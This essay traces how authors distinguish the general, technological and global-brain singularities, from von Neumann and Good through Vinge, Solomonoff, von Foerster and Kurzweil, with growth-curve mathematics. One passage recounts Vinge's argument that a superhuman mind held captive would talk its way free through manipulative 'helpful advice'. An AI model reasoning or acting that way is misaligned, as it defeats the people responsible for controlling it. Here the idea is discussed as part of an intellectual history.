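# The Singularity, the Technological Singularity and the Global Brain Singularity: How Authors Distinguish Them

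## What the three terms mean and the ideas behind them

In writing about the future, "the Singularity" means an expected break in human history, usually one that technology brings about. Authors disagree about what the break consists of. The sentence "the Singularity is near", also the title of a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, can mean at least three different things depending on who writes it.

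In the broadest sense, the claim that a singularity is near means that past trends will soon stop being a guide to what comes next, whatever the cause. This sense has no established name, but *general singularity* is a convenient label. More narrowly, the claim means that technology will soon create an intelligence greater than any human's, and that this will cause the break with past trends. This is the *technological singularity*, which many authors shorten to "the Singularity". A smaller group of writers looks for the new intelligence in the *global brain*, the whole network of people, computers and the links between them. For them, the claim can mean that this network will soon become an intelligence of a higher order than its members. *Global-brain singularity*, from the title of a book by Cadell Last, is a fair name for that transition.

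One can accept any of these claims and doubt the others. If new medicines and energy sources changed society beyond recognition within a decade, without any machine becoming more intelligent than people, that would be a general singularity but not a technological one. Similarly, a global brain might become far more capable because people and machines were better connected, even if none of them became more intelligent individually.

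Encyclopedias tend to treat "the singularity" as short for "the technological singularity". The entry on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about advanced AI, opens with "The Singularity or Technological Singularity" and treats the two as one term, with meanings that range from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also found several uses and chose one for his paper. Readers have to work out what an author means by the word from the surrounding argument, and many of these arguments go back to two short passages from the mid-twentieth century.

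### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend and fellow mathematician, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and the changes it was making to human life. The acceleration seemed to point towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

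We have von Neumann's remark only second-hand, in a single sentence by Ulam that gives no date. Ulam puts quotation marks around another von Neumann remark just before it but not around this one, so the famous phrase may be Ulam's own. In a December 1957 letter to J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam also says that he wrote the first draft hastily to meet a deadline, though there was still time for changes. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording.

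Still, both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term. Some functions simply shoot off to infinity at a point. Near an essential singularity a function behaves far worse: in any neighbourhood of the point, however small, it comes as close as one likes to every value there is, so that it has no trend at all. On the next page Ulam borrows from the same branch of mathematics again. Von Neumann's knowledge of history, he writes, shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", which is a method of extending a function beyond the region where one first knew it. A singularity is what stands in the way of such an extension. Whether or not Ulam meant the two metaphors to fit, together they describe the general singularity rather well: a forecaster extends the pattern of the past until it reaches a point that the pattern cannot cross. (Ulam's verdict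 on von Neumann as a forecaster is mixed. Most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, and the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after it never came.)

The remark contains nothing about intelligent machines. Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, is about a different problem, which is that technological progress now has to happen in a world too small and too poorly organised for it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later quoted the remark and made greater-than-human intelligence central to the idea.

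The idea of the machine had already come from a separate source. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) held that human survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early, and gave the following argument about what such a machine would do.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
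2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

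Many quotations of the passage, Chalmers's among them, stop before the proviso.

Step 4 does not follow directly from step 3, because a machine that designs better than people do may be unable to design one more intelligent than itself. To connect them, Chalmers assumes that people designed the first machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine they could design. It is itself a machine they could design, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

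Even in this form, the argument has weaknesses. It assumes that intelligence is one thing that can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers accepts this assumption for simplicity and admits that others may not. The argument also depends on each machine actually doing what it *could* do, which a war, a ban or a lack of interest might prevent. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and sets them aside.

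An intelligence explosion also requires that the gains from one machine to the next not shrink too quickly, and nothing in Good's definition guarantees that. If the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale, its successor 1.5, the next 1.75, and the gains keep halving, every machine surpasses the one before but none reaches 2. Chalmers requires much more than a small gain, since he defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

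According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and expected it to transform society in an "unimaginable" way. He was wrong about the date, but the word "unimaginable" helps explain why the two ideas became so hard to tell apart. An explosion of Good's kind would also produce a break of von Neumann's kind, although such a break need not involve an intelligence explosion.

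### Three growth curves

Neither passage contains a formula, and "accelerating" can describe several kinds of growth. In the three common kinds, the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date in only one.

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every twenty years reaches 4 after forty years and 32 after a century. It soon becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no date on the curve is special.

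Hyperbolic growth follows the formula C/(T − t), in which t is the date, T is a fixed date in the future and C is a constant. The value is C/40 when 40 years are left until T, doubles to C/20 when 20 years are left, and doubles again when 10 are left. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time that remains, and the value grows without limit as the date approaches T. This is called a *finite-time singularity*. A hyperbolic quantity grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, rather than to its size as in exponential growth. This might happen if having more inventors also made each inventor more productive.

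A sigmoid curve begins like an exponential and then levels off below a ceiling because something it depends on, such as space, energy or customers, runs short. In the table, all three quantities start at 1 and reach 2, or very nearly 2, after twenty years. The hyperbola's T is year 40, and the sigmoid's ceiling is 1,000.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
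| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 4 | diverges | 4.0 |
| 100 | 32 | – | 31 |
| 200 | 1,024 | – | 506 |
| 300 | 32,768 | – | 970 |

The dashes stand for negative numbers, which the hyperbolic formula gives after T and which make no sense for a population or the speed of a computer. The exponential and the sigmoid are practically the same curve for a hundred years, so a long record of steady doubling is poor evidence that growth has no ceiling. An exponential, however steep, does not give a date for the Singularity by itself. An author who derives a date from one has added a threshold, such as the point at which computers match the brain.

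### The speed explosion

The best-known attempt to derive a finite-time singularity from computing is what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". He traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inference, and quotes a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence.

Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and that from some date programs running on the computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one calendar year. After that they need six months, then three, and so on. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 4. After ten doublings the computers run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half of the four years is left.

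The speed at the moment of each doubling again follows the hyperbola 4/(4 − t), reaching 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. Speed alone need not produce better ideas. In a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) immediately objected that computer power does not equal smartness. Chalmers agrees that the speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, but notes that they combine well. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and nothing stops the process, intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years.

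Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked with money instead of thinking speed. In his model c is the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Two equations link them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

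According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy new members. The second makes computing cheaper at a rate that depends on how many researchers are at work on it. Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years, the pace he took to be normal in 1985. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

and the c² is the mark of hyperbolic growth. For any positive spending, c reaches infinity at a finite time. With R = 1, which means that a year's budget at the starting prices would buy the equal of the whole human community, Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it was 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. A budget a hundred times smaller delays the infinity less than fivefold.

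He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations are breaking down, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He expected a scientific community equivalent to a hundred times the existing one after about eleven years, and asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, rockets, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. Yudkowsky (1998) also rejected the literal reading. In a mailing-list post, he called the doubling passage an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario, partly because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He expected real events to be more abrupt, if anything, since the passage left out gains in intelligence.

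The example depends on everything speeding up together. If each new generation of chips needed a month in a factory, however fast the designers worked, the doubling times would shrink towards a month and no further. Their sum would then have no limit, and the hyperbola would become an exponential with a doubling time of about a month. Growth would be extraordinary, but there would be no date at which it became infinite. Physics presumably imposes a ceiling later on, which makes the whole curve a sigmoid. Chalmers accepts such limits but thinks the name "singularity" is still tolerable, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. On that view, the height of the ceiling is what matters, and the mathematical singularity is a figure of speech.

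### The global brain

The idea of a global brain comes from biology and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central concept is what the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called the *metasystem transition*. Turchin and Joslyn (1993), in *The Metasystem Transition*, define it as the uniting of several copies of a system into a larger one that has an additional mechanism for controlling them. Their classic example is the step from single cells to animals. Cells that could once survive alone began to stick together, which was at first the only form of control. Later they specialised and formed tissues and organs, and some of them took over control. Turchin notes that an animal's nervous system consists of modified cells of the same basic kind as those that live alone. An organism whose parts are themselves organisms is a *superorganism*, a word biologists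 readily apply to an ant colony. If human society is one too, its tools and buildings are part of its body, and the network of people, computers and communication links is its nervous system. Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ*, part of an online encyclopedia of cybernetic philosophy, calls that network the "global brain" and adds that no person, organisation or computer controls it.

Advocates of comparing society to an organism acknowledge doubts about how far the comparison holds. Francis Heylighen, one of the main theorists of the global brain, concedes in Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* that people compete, quarrel and misunderstand each other far too much to resemble the cells of an animal. He finds a closer match in sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone or together. He also leaves open whether further integration would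 produce one "super-being" or many enhanced individuals.

The link with the Singularity is a loose analogy. Vinge's trigger was a machine able to create a more intelligent machine. Principia Cybernetica calls this "not unlike" a global brain that becomes intelligent enough to improve its own thinking, which it regards as a metasystem transition to a level far above present human intelligence. Both involve self-improvement, but a metasystem transition does not require infinite growth. It is a change in how parts are organised and controlled, as when animals evolved from single cells without any quantity having to become infinite.

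## Vinge's step from accelerating progress to greater-than-human intelligence

Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity grew partly out of a problem he shared with other novelists. In an opinion piece for the magazine Omni in January 1983, he predicted that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own". History would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass beyond human understanding. He thought this prospect already troubled some science-fiction writers. He wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

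That passage is the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. The dictionary also quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalls first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982.

In 1983 Vinge was more certain that the Singularity would happen than how it would happen. He called the process that would lead to it "not important", as Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable*. Vinge (1993) said much more about the process in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. The paper begins with the acceleration of technological progress and predicts an upheaval as great as the first appearance of humans. Vinge also names what will bring it about: people will soon use technology to create minds more intelligent than their own.

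### A cause for the break

The essay quotes Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark. Vinge writes that von Neumann seems to be "thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect", and contrasts this with his own view: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity."

Ulam's report and Vinge's account both start from accelerating progress and arrive at a future that nobody can foresee. In Ulam's report, the acceleration itself seems to lead to the break. The forecaster's difficulty could then be that too many inventions arrive too fast, and someone with more time or more assistants might still keep up. In Vinge's account, minds more capable than the forecaster's drive progress after the break, so more time would help little, because the forecaster could never have had their ideas.

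The two accounts also differ on what happens if nobody creates a superhuman intelligence. Von Neumann's remark leaves open that progress would keep accelerating, but Vinge expected it to stop. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and he referred readers to *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book by the biologist Gunther Stent about the end of progress. People would own very powerful hardware but would be unable to automate the design work needed to improve it. In his 1998 replies to commentators, Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology would not produce a singularity without superintelligence, because the design problems would become too complex. On Vinge's account, a decade of revolutionary medicines and energy sources without superintelligence would therefore be only a golden age followed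 by a plateau.

The same replies contain a half-joking formula for such a plateau, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It supposes that the best software people can write improves only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

E = k · log₂ H

Here H is the power of the hardware, E is the effectiveness of the software and k is a constant. Each doubling of H adds k to E. If hardware power doubles every two years, the software's effectiveness therefore grows linearly, and a thousandfold increase in hardware power adds only about 10k to E. Vinge did not present this formula as a true principle, and he admitted that he had no measure of E. The formula illustrates why he would not accept a steep rise in hardware power alone as a singularity.

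Vinge expects superhuman minds to speed up progress, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a design through the survival or death of actual organisms, whereas people can try out a design in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals, and they could work on creating still more intelligent minds. This is Good's intelligence explosion, as Vinge acknowledges. He calls it a "runaway", but he told his commentators in 1998 that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He liked the word "singularity" because it suggested a place where a simple, smooth model fails.

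Fisher and Severini add a third element, competition, which they say was new in 1993. Every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else developed it first. Vinge claims that *if* the technological Singularity can happen, it will, and he takes seriously the possibility that it cannot, for instance because single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. Fisher and Severini's reading of the whole as an argument that the transformation is inevitable is therefore a little too strong.

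### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge lists four ways in which science might reach the threshold:

1. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
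4. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge treats the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which is partly justified. If each of the four routes had an even chance of success and they were independent, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. But he says the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three either all succeeded or all failed, the chance would be 75 per cent.

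Vinge observes that most people who imagine superhuman intelligence are thinking of the first route. He groups the second and third as "intelligence amplification" and thinks they are very likely an easier road, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. His more modest proposals include admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments and developing software that would make a committee function as a "combination organism", with its members' expertise separated from their egos. He also discusses surgical links to the brain. Even a direct link that carried only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would first have to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes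 with great precision.

Vinge thought the proposal to use the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest, and he wrote that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". As evidence, he gave the small example of system administrators, who at the time kept computers running with the help of Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups. He suspected that the machines would break down under their own complexity without this "group mind".

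The technological singularity can therefore include a global-brain scenario. Vinge's Singularity is technological because technology brings about the new intelligence, which may itself consist largely of people. On his definition, a global brain would qualify if it became more intelligent than any human, as a single machine would. Merely connecting people better would not be enough, however thoroughly it reorganised society. A metasystem transition, by contrast, would require only a new level of control.

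### From the Internet to Digital Gaia

In *Signs of the Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge (2008) described five scenarios and expected the Singularity to come from some combination of them. Four correspond to his 1993 routes, and the fifth comes from splitting the network route in two.

| 1993 route | 2008 scenario | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|---|
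| Computers that are "awake" | AI | A computer |
| Networks and their users | Internet | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases |
| Close interfaces | Intelligence amplification | A person working through a computer |
| Biological enhancement | Biomedical | A person with an improved brain |
| – | Digital Gaia | A network of embedded microprocessors |

Digital Gaia, named after the Greek goddess of the earth, involves the small processors inside ordinary objects. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) adds sensors and devices that act on their surroundings, some of them inside human bodies. He had hinted at the idea in 1993, when he remarked that with enough networking "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to have woken suddenly. People supply much of the intelligence in the Internet scenario but need not supply any in Digital Gaia, and Vinge expected the result to be nothing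 like a human mind.

He also thought the two would look very different to people living through them. Digital Gaia would make the everyday world so strange that few could deny the change. The Internet scenario would leave the most room for argument about whether the Singularity had happened, since there might be no explicit sign of a superhuman player. This fits poorly with the original idea of the Singularity as a break in history, because people who can still dispute whether it has happened have presumably not lost their ability to follow what is going on around them.

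One problem is that the Internet scenario has no clear threshold. Vinge writes in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". This is plausible, since no individual could write an encyclopedia of all the sciences or run an airline alone. But if the threshold is outperforming any individual, humanity crossed it long before anyone built a computer. Predicting a *future* singularity from the Internet scenario therefore requires a stricter test. Vinge's 2008 wording, that the whole should be effective enough to count as a superhuman being, leaves that test to the observer.

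In a 1996 essay attached to his 1998 replies, Vinge imagines a later stage in which a worldwide reasoning system has billions of nodes, many of them superhuman on their own. They merge into very large minds to work on a hard problem and split into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, when that is more efficient. Vinge's models are bacteria, which exchange genes across a wide range of types, and business corporations, which can grow or shrink while keeping most of their knowledge. At this stage the machine and network routes have merged, and the number of minds is no longer fixed. The 2010 talk notes suggest that machines might come to dominate such a system because they have far more room to grow in number than its few billion human members.

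### How much a prediction horizon hides

Vinge's best-known image for the effect of superhuman intelligence is the "opaque wall across the future" that science-fiction writers felt they faced. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, he went further, calling things "completely unknowable beyond that point".

The argument is sound for predictions of exactly what a superhuman mind will invent, because a forecaster would have to think of the invention first, and such a mind thinks of things the forecaster cannot. Much else may still be predictable. Someone who knows no medicine cannot predict what a good doctor will prescribe, but can predict that the patient is more likely to recover. Knowing a mind's goals, its resources and the physical laws that constrain it can help a forecaster even without knowing its plans.

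Vinge makes such forecasts himself. In 1993 he argues that nobody could keep a superhuman mind safely locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner of masters who think a million times more slowly, and says the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Whether or not the argument succeeds, he is using ordinary human reasoning to predict what a superhuman mind would do.

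The prisoner is an example of what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is different in quality. He suggests that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years without having one human insight. Only strong superhumanity supports the idea of anything like an opaque wall. A society of fast human-like minds would be hard to predict mainly because of its pace, a difficulty close to the one von Neumann's remark suggests.

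Robin Hanson, one of the 1998 commentators, objected even to the strong version. As Vinge summarises the objection, a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly, so an animal that cannot think abstractly is a poor model for people faced with a superior mind. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive reply. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. He defended with more confidence a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be *less* knowable than progress in the past. He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well. Its conscious part would be no deeper than a person's, but vast unconscious processes would feed it their results, giving it extraordinarily good intuition.

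The mild claim is the better one, and Vinge needs it. His 1993 essay holds that people can still set the initial conditions of the Singularity and so make it less harmful. Trying to do so would be pointless if they could know nothing of what followed. But he never settled on the mild claim. In notes from 2010, he again answered "no" when he asked whether anyone knew more about the world after the Singularity, but he also predicted that superhuman beings would have reason to keep ordinary humans around as a backup in case of disaster.

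How hard the Singularity is to understand also depends on how greater-than-human intelligence is reached. People who become more intelligent gradually, through better interfaces or biology, might understand each stage as they reach it. Vinge reports in 2010 that many enthusiasts preferred this route, intelligence amplification, because it could make the Singularity as easy to navigate as earlier technological revolutions. People who stayed unenhanced could find the same events as baffling as the arrival of an alien machine.

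### The dates

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. He separately wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the 2005 and 2030 dates in response to Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years.

Both forecasts rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge reports that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, nearly the same range as Vinge's own. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another suspected that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every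 two years, the smaller gap would take about twenty years to close and the larger one about sixty-six. Uncertainty about neurons could therefore move the date when hardware matches the brain by nearly half a century.

In 2008 and 2010, Vinge stood by the range of 2005 to 2030, provided that no catastrophe intervened. He noted in 2010 that the hardware still seemed to be on Moravec's schedule. In 1998 he had written that if engineers began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic methods resembling biology, the Singularity was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in biological terms. This was a good guess, though its timing was somewhat early. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that acquire their abilities through training rather than from hand-written rules.

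The thirty-year forecast failed, since nobody had created a generally superhuman intelligence by 2023. As of December 2026, the wider forecast has four years left, and it looks much less eccentric than it did in 1993. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that as many as 10,000 AI agents working together had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses this and other results from the same autumn. A system that settles questions that generations of mathematicians failed to answer has greater-than-human ability in at least one demanding field. But the Singularity has not yet happened by the standard of Vinge's 2010 notes, which require creatures that surpass humans in "every intellectual and creative dimension".

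Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks that existing self-improving programs do not come near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman expects major improvements that need new ideas to remain human work for the foreseeable future. That forecast was risky in a year when AI was overtaking mathematicians on their own problems. His objection also applies more to Good's intelligence explosion than to Vinge's threshold. Klainerman takes Vinge to have predicted a machine that improves itself without human help, but three of the four routes Vinge described in 1993 need no such machine, and in two of those three, people are part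 of the system that becomes superhuman.

People may never agree on when greater-than-human intelligence arrived. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", which takes perhaps less than 100 hours, from a "soft takeoff", which lasts for years and whose beginning and end may be debated. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", a claim Klainerman quotes and disputes. A black hole's event horizon is the point of no return, which a traveller can cross well before reaching the centre. Altman's statement can therefore be true even if the event Vinge dated, the arrival of an intelligence greater than any human's, is still to come.

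## The singularity as acceleration across history, from von Foerster to Korotayev

Vinge refused to count acceleration alone as a singularity. Other writers start from acceleration and try to measure it by plotting world population, or the major turning points of evolution and history, against time and asking where the curve is heading. Artificial intelligence plays a part in some of these accounts, but not in the oldest, which appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960.

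### The population doomsday of 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, called their paper *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted a formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. In 1960, 66.87 years remained until 2026.87, which falls in mid-November 2026. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives about 64, and dividing 179 billion by 64 gives 2.8 billion, slightly below the true figure of roughly 3 billion. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. The formula gives 179 billion people one year before that date and about 60 trillion one day before it. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the formula is practically the simple hyperbola described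 earlier, and it has the same finite-time singularity.

The formula came from a hypothesis about communication. In the usual model of a population, growth per head falls as numbers rise, because the members compete for food and space, and the result is a sigmoid curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that creatures able to communicate would form coalitions instead, until the whole population behaved like a single player in a game against nature. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, puts the contrast in terms of bacteria, which multiply in a dish but cannot think of ways to improve it. If more people meant better technology and better living conditions, growth per head would rise with numbers:

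dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a is a constant and k is the exponent, estimated from the data as 0.99. If k were exactly 1, the right-hand side would be a·N². The same squared term causes the explosive growth of the research community in Solomonoff's model, although that community grows by buying machines rather than through births, as von Foerster's population does.

The curve differed from the estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. The three authors playfully calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula also placed Adam, as a population of one, about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

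The exact day was at least partly a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, published on that day, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who pointed out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper allows an error of five and a half years either way, so its range runs from 2021 to 2032. As early as 1960, Time magazine told its readers that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

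The population instead grew by about a billion every twelve years, according to Our World in Data (2022). The table compares that record with the formula, in billions of people.

| Date | Formula | Actual, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |

For three decades the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* in *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993, which agrees with the table. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), published a month before the predicted date, gave the population as around 8.3 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the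 mid-2080s.

Population growth began to slow long before the total fell below the curve. The formula requires an annual growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 per cent in 1960 and 12.6 per cent in 2019. The actual rate reached 2.3 per cent in the 1960s, more than the formula required, and then declined, falling below 1 per cent in 2019. The earlier fast growth kept the total above the curve until the 1990s, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the slowdown for a quarter of a century.

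Population growth stopped following von Foerster's formula because people had fewer children. According to Our World in Data (2024), the average number of children per woman has fallen from more than five in the 1960s to 2.3. In Gibbs's article, Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but harsh on the paper, whose closing pages propose a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady by halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just above two children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the birth rate today is roughly half what it was in 1960. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for curbing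 population growth before the planet's limits did. The fall in births is close to what the paper proposed, though probably few of the couples who had smaller families were thinking of the world's population.

The end of hyperbolic growth was itself a break with the past. The trend had held, at least roughly, for two thousand years, but a forecaster who relied on it in 1960 would have been badly wrong by 2011. The break was therefore a modest kind of general singularity, even though growth slowed and no superhuman intelligence was needed to cause it.

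### Kurzweil's two singularities

The acceleration Ray Kurzweil describes starts much earlier than von Foerster's and covers far more than population. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides the history of the universe by where information is stored. It is stored in atoms and molecules in the first epoch, in DNA in the second, in brains in the third and in technology in the fourth. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and the universe "wakes up".

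Kurzweil calls the process behind this sequence the *law of accelerating returns*. Evolution, whether biological or technological, speeds up because each stage uses the products of the one before it to build the next. DNA made brains possible, for example, and brains then produced technology within a fraction of the time that DNA had needed. He estimates that the rate of "paradigm shifts", changes in basic technical approach, now doubles every ten years. At the pace of the year 2000, he writes, the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress, and the twenty-first will amount to something like 20,000. (A plain doubling every decade gives about 15,000, which is near enough for a figure of this sort.)

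Kurzweil first defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This is the general singularity with technology as its cause. Two pages later he calls it the culmination of the merger between biological thinking and technology, and says its most important implication is that technology will far exceed the best human traits. Here he is describing the technological singularity. He quotes von Neumann, Vinge and Good as forerunners of one idea, and says the Singularity "has many faces".

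Of the two meanings, Kurzweil uses the general one for the long historical curve, but he describes that curve as exponential, so it contains no special date. He bases his dates on intelligence instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts, quotes his predictions that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human being can, and that in 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with what they have created. Kurzweil chose the billionfold threshold, and someone who thought a thousandfold increase transformative enough would place the Singularity much earlier on the same curve.

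Mathematically, Kurzweil writes, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth stays finite throughout. The break exists for people with unenhanced brains, who cannot keep up. Those who merge with the technology will become more intelligent along with it and may see only continued progress. His Singularity thus depends on the observer, unlike the infinity in von Foerster's population equation, which is the same for every observer.

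In The Technium, an online book about technology, Kevin Kelly objected that a mathematical singularity is an illusion, as any chart of exponential growth will show. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but said that the Singularity had never been about infinity. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past from outside. His example was the early Internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only specialists noticed, but ten years later an identical-looking rise from 10 million to 80 million transformed society.

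The example shows how a smooth trend can begin to matter at a certain level. Factors outside the curve set that level, here how many people use computers and what they use them for. Kurzweil's chapter describes a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable, but redrawing the chart with a different vertical scale can move the knee to any date.

### Two lists of milestones and their equations

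Kurzweil plots important events from the origin of life to the personal computer as evidence that the acceleration is very old. One axis of his chart shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, compared with fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

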